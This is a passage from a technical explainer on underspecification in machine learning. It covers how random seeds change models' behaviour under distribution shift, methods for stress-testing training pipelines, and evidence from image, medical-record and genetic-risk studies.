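After 64 epochs, the true standard deviation between runs was about 0.033 points, so real differences between runs accounted for only about a twentieth of the variance. After four epochs, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, and real differences accounted for most of the variance.

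Summers and Dinneen's results fit this account. An image adds to the noise only if some runs get it right and others get it wrong, so 10.7% disagreement allows a standard deviation in test-set accuracy of up to $\sqrt{0.107/20{,}000}$, or 0.23 percentage points, which is close to what they measured.

Jordan's result confirms that the runs of a well-trained pipeline have practically equal risk, which places them all in $F^*$. The runs still make different predictions on individual inputs, so the result is compatible with underspecification, even though it is sometimes a reason to worry less about seeds.

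### Two exceptions

Fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further on a new task, can be unstable enough for the seed to change the model's quality. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, BERT-Base, test accuracy had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.80 points, but the true SD was only 0.21. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Picking the best of several runs is therefore reasonable for BERT-Large, but for BERT-Base it mostly fits the validation set. The top 15% of BERT-Base seeds on that set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

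The other exception is data from a different distribution. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and estimated the true standard deviation of accuracy on five test sets.

| Test set | True SD of accuracy, points |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected to match it | 0.071 |
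| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

Comparing the copies measures underspecification directly. The variance in accuracy between copies was 57 times as large on the drawings as on the validation set. Validation accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation on the drawings, so it was almost useless for predicting which copies would do better on them.

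The differences are still modest, with about one pair in every 50 runs more than a point apart on the drawings. But they are averages over whole test sets, and the differences on one kind of input can be larger.

Jordan links the result to an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, in which the initial weights have more effect on behaviour when inputs are unlike any in training. The mole classifier is a simple case, because training on the photographs never changed $c$.

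### Small groups of patients or photographs

Zhuang and colleagues also found that overall accuracy varied less between runs than accuracy on parts of the data. They compared runs with only algorithmic noise, only implementation noise, and both. When they trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, two runs disagreed on 14.9% of images if only algorithmic noise was present and 14.7% if only implementation noise was, while overall accuracy barely changed.

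On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 23 times as large for the most variable class as for all 100 classes together. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Zhuang and colleagues studied an attribute for which only 1,387 of the 24,267 positive examples were men. The standard deviation of the rate at which the network missed positive cases was 4.6 times as large for men as for everyone together. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that randomness in training can worsen bias against underrepresented groups.

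Much of this probably comes from small samples. Noise from a test set of $n$ images is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. One class of CIFAR-100 has a hundredth of the test images, so its accuracy would have about ten times the SD of overall accuracy even if every run were equally good. If the CelebA test set has the same proportions as the data above, sampling alone would give a ratio of $\sqrt{24{,}267/1{,}387}$, or 4.2, which is close to the measured 4.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that some runs are worse for men in general. But an auditor with few positive examples from a group can't judge a model reliably from its score on them, and which of these people the model gets wrong depends on chance.

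### What identical runs cost

AMD's guide *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes fixing the seeds, which adds little overhead, from making every operation deterministic. Summers and Dinneen estimated the overhead of the second at about 15% for the GPU library they used. Zhuang and colleagues measured ten common image networks and found that it increased GPU time by between 1% and 111%, depending on the network and the chip. Their highest figure, 746% of the normal time, came from a small network with unusually large filters on an old chip.

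For language models, the slowdown from deterministic training has been shrinking. Qiang and colleagues report that a deterministic mode slowed one step of training, the backward pass of attention, by up to 37.9%. They made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast by rescheduling the work so that processors wait less for their turn to add. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes end-to-end deterministic training with "minimal performance overhead", though it gives no overall figure. One of its methods gives each processor its own running total, then adds the totals in a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed from a similar change in the software that runs trained models.

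The main benefit of making runs match bit for bit is easier debugging. If two runs that should match don't, the first operation where they differ shows where to look for the fault. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) uses this comparison in production training, where faults can go unnoticed for a long time and overall measures such as the loss are too noisy to locate them.

### Which sources to vary

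To measure how much the models from a pipeline can differ, an engineer should give every run new seeds for initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout. Varying only one of these would probably be enough in long training, but it may understate the spread in short training and fine-tuning. GPU arithmetic can stay in its fast, nondeterministic mode unless the runs have to be repeatable.

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialized ones, though this varied between tasks. Ten fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may therefore behave alike even if repeating the pretraining would have led to different behaviour.

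The test set should stay the same across runs. On four tabular datasets, Raste and colleagues compared the effect of changing the training seed with that of changing the random train-test split. For a neural network predicting California house prices, the squared error varied over a range of 0.019 with the seed and 0.062 with the split. A new split changes the test examples as well as the model, so part of the larger range comes from differences in how hard the test sets were. On bicycle rental data, a split that gave one algorithm a good or bad score did the same for the other three.

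Each run's predictions on every test example are also worth saving, because they are needed to calculate disagreement between runs and to separate real variation from test-set noise. Ten runs are enough for a rough picture, but a standard deviation estimated from them is uncertain by about a quarter.

Deterministic training can make each of these runs repeatable, but it doesn't improve the resulting model. If the seed gives the mole classifier a negative $c$, deterministic training will return the ruler rule every time. An engineer who never changes the seed will see consistent results and no sign that the same pipeline could also have returned the border rule.

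## How to stress-test a pipeline and read the results

To find out whether a pipeline can return both rules, the engineer has to run it several times and test the resulting models on inputs where the rules differ. This is a stress test, meaning an evaluation that checks a required behaviour which held-out accuracy does not check. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the required behaviour as a statement that a test could show to be false.
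2. Choose a stress test for it.
3. Retrain the pipeline several times with small changes, such as a new seed.
4. Confirm that the models have practically equal held-out performance.
5. Run the stress test on every model.
6. Judge the spread of the results.

D'Amour and Heller recommend specifying stress tests for any pipeline that will be used in practice. They also expect engineers to repeat the process, because the requirements and the world keep changing.

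### Turning a requirement into a test

A requirement such as "The classifier should be robust to rulers" can't be tested, because it doesn't define a failure. A better version is "Adding or removing a ruler changes the diagnosis for fewer than 1% of photographs from our clinics", which specifies the inputs, the measurement and the limit. The engineer should set the limit before seeing any results, or she may be tempted to choose one that the current model meets. The limit also determines how much data she needs. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, she needs about 300 photographs with no changed diagnoses, because if the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time.

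*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes three kinds of stress test.

A stratified test divides ordinary held-out examples by some attribute and compares performance between the groups, for instance a mole classifier's accuracy on light and dark skin. It requires a record of the attribute but no new photographs. However, it can't test combinations that never occur in the training distribution. If every melanoma has a ruler beside it and no harmless mole does, the border rule and the ruler rule both score 100% on the photographs with rulers and on those without.

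A shifted test measures performance on data from a different distribution. Engineers can create the data by altering existing examples, as in ImageNet-C, which adds blur, pixelation and other artificial damage to ImageNet validation photographs. They can also collect new data under different conditions, as in ObjectNet. The result is an average, so it doesn't reveal the cause of a drop in performance. For example, photographs from a new clinic may differ in camera, lighting and patients all at once.

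A contrastive test runs a model on matched versions of the same input and counts how often the prediction changes when it should not. For example, an engineer could photograph each mole with and without a ruler. She doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis, since the two predictions only have to match, and differences in difficulty between moles matter less because the test compares each mole with itself. However, a model that calls every mole harmless would pass, so she also has to check accuracy. If she edits the ruler out of a photo instead of taking a second one, the model may react to traces of the editing.

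### Retraining the models

D'Amour and colleagues mostly varied only the seed, keeping the data, architecture and hyperparameters fixed. An engineer who does this should check that the seed controls every random choice she means to vary. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling. All three runs therefore used the same data order, and the paper treats its standard deviations as a lower bound. Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that this would matter little in long training, but it could matter in fine-tuning. Saving the identifiers of the first few batches in each run would reveal the problem.

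Next, the engineer compares the runs' held-out performance using a tolerance she chose in advance. A run that failed to train, or that scores clearly worse than the others, is not in $F^*$. She should report it separately, because ordinary validation would have rejected it, and including it with the others would make the pipeline look more underspecified than it is.

### Fifty ResNets and thirty BiTs

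D'Amour and colleagues followed this procedure in their image experiment. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on about 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights but differed in the fine-tuning seed and the initial values of the new final layer.

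They then tested both sets of models on ImageNet-C at the highest of its five severity levels, and on ObjectNet. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the SD between models in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | SD | BiT | SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
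| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The first check is how much accuracy varies between models. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy on pixelated images is more than twenty times that on held-out images. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such models would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones.

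Some of this spread is noise from the finite test set. A simple estimate treats every answer as a toss of the same biased coin, which gives the binomial formula. For $n = 50{,}000$ images and an accuracy of $p = 0.197$, the SD would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.197 \times 0.803}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0018,$$

or 0.18 percentage points. The measured SD of 2.4 points is 13 times as large, so test-set noise can't explain it.

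The binomial formula also overstates the noise, because images that every model gets right or every model gets wrong add none. On CIFAR-10, Jordan found that the formula gave about 2.5 times the actual variance between runs. This makes the pixelation result more convincing, but it also means that a spread below the binomial figure can still reflect real differences between models. On the 18,574 ObjectNet images whose classes also occur in ImageNet, the binomial SD for ResNet-50 is 0.32 points, larger than the measured 0.2, so we need a better test to tell whether the models really differ there.

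Accuracy alone also doesn't measure how much the models' predictions differ. On average, two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16.0% of all held-out images, 24.5% of those in classes shared with ObjectNet, and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Two BiT models disagreed on 6.4%, 9.4% and 25.3%. Each ResNet-50 model gets only about a quarter of the ObjectNet images right, so much of the disagreement there must come from images that both models get wrong in different ways. Which wrong answer a model gives doesn't affect its accuracy, but it may still matter to a user who acts on individual predictions.

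### Whether held-out accuracy predicts the result

If held-out accuracy predicted which models do well on the stress test, ordinary validation could find them. To check this, rank the $k$ models by held-out accuracy and again by stress-test accuracy, and let $d_i$ be the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

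The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. D'Amour and colleagues found that $\rho$ between held-out accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.47, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71. For the ImageNet-C corruptions they used ordinary correlations, and all the intervals included zero.

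These intervals are wide, so they don't show that the correlations are zero. A correlation of 0.25 measured on 50 models has an interval from −0.03 to 0.49.

Noise in the held-out score also limits how high the correlation can be. Among Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet models, the measured SD of held-out accuracy was 0.118 points, but the true SD was only 0.034. Even if true held-out accuracy perfectly determined accuracy under shift, and the noise in the two scores were unrelated, the measured held-out score would correlate with accuracy under shift at only about 0.034/0.118, or 0.29. So a low correlation between the scores doesn't prove that the true accuracies are unrelated. But the engineer has only the measured score, which is a poor guide to which seed to pick.

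Accuracy on one stress test is often a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Jordan compared accuracies on five image collections in pairs. Only the accuracies on artistic renditions and drawings were noticeably correlated ($R^2 = 0.14$), probably because both collections contain many sketches. For every other pair, $R^2$ was below 0.01. A team that needs good performance on both drawings and objects in unusual positions therefore has to test for both.

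### The permutation test

The third check is whether some models are systematically better than others, or whether the errors are spread among them by chance. D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test, which works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for each model and one column for each test image. Enter 1 if the model is right about the image and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Average each row to get the model's accuracy, and calculate the SD of these accuracies.
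3. Within each column, shuffle the entries at random. The number of models that are right about each image stays the same, so hard images remain hard, but any consistent advantage of one model disappears.
4. Calculate the SD of the row averages again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the SD is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose models A and B are tested on 1,000 photographs. Only A is right on 30 of them, and only B is right on 10. On the other 960, the models are both right or both wrong, so shuffling their results changes nothing. On each of the 40 where they differ, shuffling has a 50% chance of swapping their results. The chance that shuffling produces a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is 0.2%, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be luck.

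On ObjectNet, D'Amour and colleagues obtained p-values of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.000 (rounded) for BiT. On the standard ImageNet test set, the values were 0.203 and 0.474. The models therefore differ systematically on ObjectNet, although the binomial comparison for ResNet-50 did not show this. Their scores on the ImageNet test set look much as they would if errors were random.

The BiT results are hard to reconcile. If the held-out differences between BiT models were pure noise, they wouldn't predict accuracy on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs, but the rank correlation was 0.47. Some held-out differences may be real but too small for the test to detect, or the correlation may be partly luck.

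With enough images, the permutation test will detect even trivial differences, so its p-value doesn't measure how large they are. Jordan's estimate of the true variance measures the size of the excess that the test detects, because the noise term he subtracts is the average variance that the shuffles produce. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, the differences are systematic but small, and critics object that accuracy there follows a predictable trend across models. The pixelation result is much stronger evidence of underspecification.

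The test also assumes that the images are independent. If a clinic took five photographs of each mole, the engineer should use the same shuffle for all five. Otherwise a model that misjudges one mole five times may look systematically worse.

### Small groups and small test sets

In a stratified test, a group's accuracy may vary more between models only because the group is small, as in the CelebA results. One can check for this by shuffling the group labels between patients, keeping each group the same size, and recalculating how much the group's accuracy varies between models. If accuracy varies as much in the random groups as in the real one, there is no evidence that the pipeline is less stable for that group. D'Amour and colleagues used this kind of test to compare skin types in dermatology.

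Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness on only 100 inputs, and their two experiments show when that is enough. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no pixel change below a given size would alter the prediction. It is like a contrastive test that covers every small edit at once. Across ten small networks trained on handwritten digits with different seeds, accuracy had an SD of 0.057 points, while certified robustness at one edit size averaged 54.3% with an SD of 28.9 points.

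Binomial noise with 100 inputs has an SD of at most 5 points, so most of that spread is real. Le and Cao also split the inputs into two halves, and the models' results on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher. On photographs of frost on Mars, however, the SD was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six edit sizes, close to the binomial figure, and the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.311. Much of that spread may be noise, and determining how much would require more test inputs.

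Two features of the digits experiment make the contrast with accuracy look stronger. Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. They also gave the program five minutes per input and counted the input as a failure if the proof took longer, even if no small edit would change the prediction.

### Too few runs

Three or five runs give only a rough idea of how much a pipeline varies. If the results follow a bell curve, an SD estimated from $k$ runs has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2(k-1)}$ times the SD. The table also gives the 95% interval for the true SD when the measured SD is 1 point.

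| Runs | Standard error of the SD | 95% interval for the true SD, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.25 |

Comparisons between pipelines have the same problem. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared variants of an image-recognition method with three seeds each. Two variants differed by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. The paper says this doesn't establish that they perform equally.

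With only a few runs, you can also miss a rare failure. If one seed in ten produces a model that fails the stress test, the chance of seeing no failure is 59% with five runs, 35% with ten and 0.5% with fifty.

### Too many tests

ImageNet-C has 15 main kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 tests. Even if no model were better than another, about four of these tests would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00067. The smallest valid p-value from a permutation test with n shuffles is 1/(n + 1), so each test needs at least 1,499 shuffles to reach that threshold.

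All 75 tests use the same photographs, so they overlap, which makes the correction strict. A team can avoid most of the problem by choosing, before testing, the few corruptions that matter for its product. Test-set noise alone is very unlikely to have produced the pixelation result, even though it is the most extreme of the 75.

### What seeds leave out

Even if models from different seeds all pass a stress test, the pipeline may still be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that changing seeds explores only part of $F^*$, because the same optimizer tends to find similar solutions. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* describes a broader search that trains several models together under a constraint that forces them to rely on different features of the data. Standard training misses most of the predictive features found this way, and the number of models that can satisfy the constraint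 measures how underspecified the task is.

The engineer can also broaden the search by varying choices where she has no good reason to prefer one option over another, such as the learning rate within a range that gives equal held-out accuracy. She should analyse those runs separately, because the differences between them are no longer due to chance alone.

### Whether larger pretrained models vary less

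The BiT models were far more accurate than the ResNets under every shift, but their accuracy didn't consistently vary less. Their standard deviation was a third of the ResNets' on pixelated images, but more than twice as large under changed contrast and on ObjectNet. D'Amour and Heller also report that the pattern persisted in the larger model.

The percentage scale accounts for part of this, since accuracy can vary more easily near 50% than near 10%. Converting accuracy to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, corrects for this by roughly dividing the SD by $p(1-p)$. On that scale, BiT's spread is much smaller than ResNet-50's for pixelation (0.03 against 0.15) and motion blur (0.03 against 0.08), similar for contrast and brightness, and still twice as large on ObjectNet. The comparison probably understates BiT's spread, because all its copies shared one pretraining run.

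Results from 2026 also give no general sign that size reduces the spread:

- *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared two models that match images with text, each trained with three seeds. The SD of average accuracy on tasks without task-specific training was 0.27 points with a tiny text encoder and 0.40 with a giant one. With so few seeds, these can't be told apart.
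- *KALE* (2026) compared seven runs of one method for adjusting a large pretrained image model. The runs differed only in the lowest learning rate they reached. The SD was 1.16 points on traffic signs but 4.3 and 5.3 on two tasks with computer-generated scenes.
- *GRAIN* (2026) found negligible variation between runs in four image models when the training classes were balanced. When some classes were rare in training, ViT-base, the largest of the four, varied more than the others.

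Other studies find that some pretrained models vary much more between seeds than others, though not on shifted data. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) fine-tuned models to identify infrastructure in satellite images, and the SD of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.002 to 0.029 depending on the model. *MVC-Bench* (2026) measured the gap between medical models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy, and the SD of that gap ranged from 0.25 to 2.49. Both studies used three seeds per model. With so few, the SDs of two equally stable models can easily differ by a factor of five, so some of the apparent differences in stability are probably due to chance.

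Fine-tuning on very few examples can be much less stable. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a pretrained model to find objects in several small image collections. Across three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. Small test sets don't obviously explain this variation, because the collection with the most test images (500) had one of the largest relative spreads and the one with the fewest (34) had the smallest. A team that adapts a pretrained model this way needs to repeat the adaptation with several seeds, even if the original model was stable.

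## Medical images, health records and genetic risk scores

Engineers build many medical image models by taking a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuning it on a smaller set of patients' images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned models this way with different random seeds, some on photographs of the retina and others on photographs of skin. They also trained sets of models on hospital records and on genetic data. The evidence is much stronger in some of these studies than in others.

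### Retinal photographs from a new camera

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. A model that grades photographs of the retina could help clinics with few eye specialists. These clinics use many kinds of camera, so the model has to work on images from a camera not represented in its training data.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 10 copies of one network, changing only the seed. The test photographs came from five types of camera, four of which had also supplied training images. The 10 models had nearly the same AUC on the full held-out set, but their AUCs varied more on the 287 images from the fifth camera type. A test set this small adds noise, but the p-value for the larger spread was 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

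A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. Two of the models had almost the same calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but different curves on the new one. AUC can miss this kind of difference because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If one model gave every patient half the risk that the other did, their AUCs would be identical, but a clinic that referred everyone above a 20% risk would refer far fewer people with the first model.

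Miller and colleagues found on many datasets that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under distribution shift, but they accept the retina study as evidence of underspecification. The study covers only one unfamiliar type of camera, so it can't show how often a new camera would produce the same result.

A more recent experiment found a larger effect with public data. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a compact network with four seeds on 2,930 images from APTOS, a collection from several clinics and cameras. They tested each trained network on 366 more APTOS images and on 1,744 images from Messidor-2, a separate collection taken with one model of camera. Their main measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the network's severity grades with the reference grades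 and penalizes large errors more than small ones. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Four seeds | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean QWK | 0.882 | 0.410 |
| SD between seeds | 0.009 | 0.057 |

Four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the variance on Messidor-2 is 40 times the variance on APTOS. If the true variances were equal and the results normally distributed, a ratio that large would occur in fewer than 1% of such comparisons. The large fall in the mean is a separate problem. It occurred with every seed, so it looks structural, although graders may also have applied different standards to the two collections.

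The seed greatly affected how well the model detected retinopathy severe enough for referral. Messidor-2 has 457 images of such cases. The best of the four models flagged 160 of them (35%) and the worst flagged 73 (16%). The run that Boumeshed and colleagues had chosen as their main model happened to be the best of the four on Messidor-2, so reporting it alone would have given too favourable a picture.

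Part of the failure was again poor calibration. For the main model, the best threshold for referral was a predicted risk of 0.187 on APTOS but only 0.007 on Messidor-2. Choosing new grade boundaries with labelled Messidor-2 images raised its QWK from 0.455 to 0.583, which recovered about a third of the loss. QWK also depended on preprocessing, falling from 0.455 to 0.326 when the investigators left out a contrast-enhancement step for the Messidor-2 images. That drop was about as large as the difference between the best and worst seeds. An engineer whose model does badly at a new clinic should therefore check that the clinic prepares its images in the same way before retraining it.

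*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 benchmark of glaucoma-screening models, also describes the variation between seeds as "non-negligible". Some models with competitive average scores varied more between runs than others.

### Skin conditions and skin type

In the second imaging study, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 10 copies of a network that identifies skin conditions from clinical photographs. Again, the copies differed only in seed and had nearly the same overall held-out accuracy. For a stratified stress test, they divided the test cases by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and measured each model's accuracy in each group.

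Accuracy varied more within the skin-type groups than overall, especially for types II and IV, which made up 10.7% and 19.6% of the test cases. As with the CelebA photographs, small groups give noisier results. Sampling alone would make accuracy vary about $1/\sqrt{0.107} \approx 3.1$ times as much for type II as for the whole test set, and 2.3 times as much for type IV. To allow for this, the researchers compared the real groups with random groups of the same size. The p-values for four skin-type groups were 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03.

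Miller and colleagues object that the skin study didn't correct these values for multiple testing, and the objection is right. Suppose the seed affected no skin type more than a random group of patients. Four independent tests would still give at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower with probability

$$1 - 0.97^4 \approx 0.11.$$

The Bonferroni correction raises the p-value of 0.03 to 0.12. Fisher's method, which combines all four p-values into a single test, gives 0.13. So the study doesn't establish that accuracy varies more with the seed for any skin type than for other patients. D'Amour and colleagues called the analysis exploratory.

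The study doesn't show that the models are equally fair, either. It had only 10 models and a few hundred cases in some groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if all the variation was sampling noise, a hospital that audited two of these models on the same test set could find a worrying gap between skin types in only one of them.

Larger test sets would help, but images of dark skin are still scarce. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) uses the images in a public dermatology collection that are labeled for visible signs of disease. There are 1,524 such images of light skin and 424 of dark skin, or 1,176 and 242 without duplicates. If a model is right about 80% of the time, testing it on 242 images measures its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and testing it on 1,176 images narrows that to 2.3. A team that also needs some of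 the images for training will have a wider margin of error.

*Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* reports accuracy gaps between younger and older patients and between women and men that were consistent across many pretrained eye-imaging models. Gaps like these probably come mainly from the data or from the difficulty of the cases, and retraining won't remove them. But each result is an average over three runs, which hides some of the variation caused by the random seed.

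*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured how much a speech-recognition model's results varied across six training runs that differed only in seed. Performance was worst for Black speakers at every level of audio compression tested, but results for this group varied between runs by 2.7 times the width of the confidence interval calculated from a single run. That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test recordings, so an auditor who relied on it would be far too confident about the size of the gap.

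Models with nearly equal overall scores can also pass different fairness checks. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* describes a contest to grade the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, with a test set of 814 patients. The top two models had quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) values of 0.884 and 0.874, well within each other's margins of error. The winner was the only one of nine models whose QWK did not differ significantly between demographic groups. The runner-up failed that check but passed two others, which compared error rates between groups. The contestants used different data and methods, so random seeds alone don't explain these differences. A hospital choosing between the two models would have needed to decide which check mattered for its patients, because the overall scores were too close to settle the choice.

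### Predicting kidney injury from hospital records

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, used records from the US Veterans Health Administration to develop a model that predicts it up to 48 hours in advance. D'Amour and colleagues retrained this kind of model on the records of 703,782 patients. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a record in time order and carries a running summary from each step to the next. At each six-hour step, it estimates the risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours.

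They trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three recurrent unit designs, and compared them by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of kidney injuries for which the model raises an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the area summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. The area also depends on how common kidney injury is, so they normalized it to remove that effect. The 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100.

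Hospital records contain information about the patient's body, such as the level of creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys fail, but also about how the hospital works. If a ward takes routine blood samples early every morning, a sample taken at another hour, or an unusually long list of tests, often means a doctor is already worried. The time and type of a test can therefore help predict kidney injury even without its result. This is a real pattern in the training data, and a model that uses it will score better on the held-out test. But if another hospital takes its routine samples in the afternoon, the same pattern will lead to wrong predictions there.

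In the first version of the stress test, the investigators changed the recorded time of day and left the patient's measurements alone. In the second, they also reduced the laboratory tests during the hospital stay to one common panel. A model that relied only on the patient's condition should hardly react to the first version. The second is harder to interpret because it removes some medical information, so a good model might reasonably change its predictions.

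The overall scores give little evidence of underspecification here. The models' scores spanned 2.0 points on the original data and 1.47 and 1.74 points on the two altered versions, so altering the data did not widen the differences between models. Much of the variation also came from differences between the three designs rather than between seeds.

The evidence from individual decisions is stronger. D'Amour and colleagues took two models of the same design that differed only in seed, and counted how often the changes to time and tests flipped a decision from predicting kidney injury to not predicting it, or the reverse. The number of flips in each direction depended on the seed, and the two models mostly flipped at different patients and times. Many flips probably involve patients whose predicted risk is close to the alarm threshold, where a small change is enough, and those patients differ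 between the two models. Still, for a doctor who acts on each alarm, moving the hour of a blood test can change the warning for one patient under one seed and for another patient under a different seed.

Statisticians have found similar instability in simpler models. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* reports a simulation of 1,000 models, each developed on a different sample of 100 patients. Their estimates of the average risk in the same subgroup were mostly between 10% and 30%. The models differed in their data rather than their seeds, so the result concerns small samples more than arbitrary choices in training. The paper also finds that risk estimates for individual patients are often severely unstable.

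An engineer might respond by removing the timestamps, or by requiring the model to follow medical knowledge, as *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) does for prostate cancer. A later evaluation of the original kidney model, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, found that it works, "but not without some tweaking".

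### Genetic scores for eye pressure

A polygenic risk score estimates a trait from many genetic variants, each with a small effect. If $g_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_j \beta_j g_j,$$

where the weights $\beta_j$ come from training data. D'Amour and colleagues built scores for the pressure inside the eye, which is a risk factor for glaucoma, from the UK Biobank, a large British collection of health and genetic data.

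People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that doesn't affect eye pressure can still predict it if it lies near one that does. Including all the correlated variants would add little information, so geneticists usually group them into clusters and use one representative of each. This study had 4,054 variants in 129 clusters. The investigators assembled 1,000 sets of representatives and built a score from each. They chose one set using the rule in a standard genetics program and the others at random.

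A short calculation shows why the choice can matter so much in a new population. Suppose one variant in a cluster really changes eye pressure, with effect $b$, and the score uses a neighbour whose correlation with it is $r$ in the training population. Rescale both variants to have mean 0 and variance 1. Least squares then gives the neighbour the weight $br$. If the correlation in another population is $r'$, the mean squared error from this cluster there is

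$$b^2\,(1 + r^2 - 2rr').$$

For example, two neighbours might both have $r = 0.95$. In the training population $r' = r$, and the error is $0.10\,b^2$ for either one, so a held-out test can't distinguish them. If the first neighbour's correlation is 0.9 in the new population and the second's is 0.4, the first gives an error of $0.19\,b^2$ and the second $1.14\,b^2$. Leaving the cluster out would give an error of $b^2$, so including the second neighbour makes the prediction worse. This happens whenever $r'$ is less than half of $r$. The numbers in this example are invented, but correlations between variants do differ between populations with different ancestry.

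The 1,000 scores performed about equally well on British people outside the training data, but their performance varied far more on a group the study labels "non-British". The score that the standard program chose did slightly better than most on the British test data but no better than the others on the second group. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.20. The correlation is very unlikely to be zero, but it is too small to help anyone choose a score. As with the ImageNet models, test-set noise reduces the correlation when the scores are nearly equal on the British data, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

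This study has 1,000 scores, far more models than the other three studies, and it shows that underspecification doesn't require a neural network. Each model is a weighted sum, and the arbitrary choice is which variants to include. An engineer who always used the standard program's representatives would not have found the problem by retraining with another seed. She would have had to notice that the choice was arbitrary and vary it deliberately. The study covers only one trait and one pair of populations, however, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other scores.

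### Seeds, hospitals and published results

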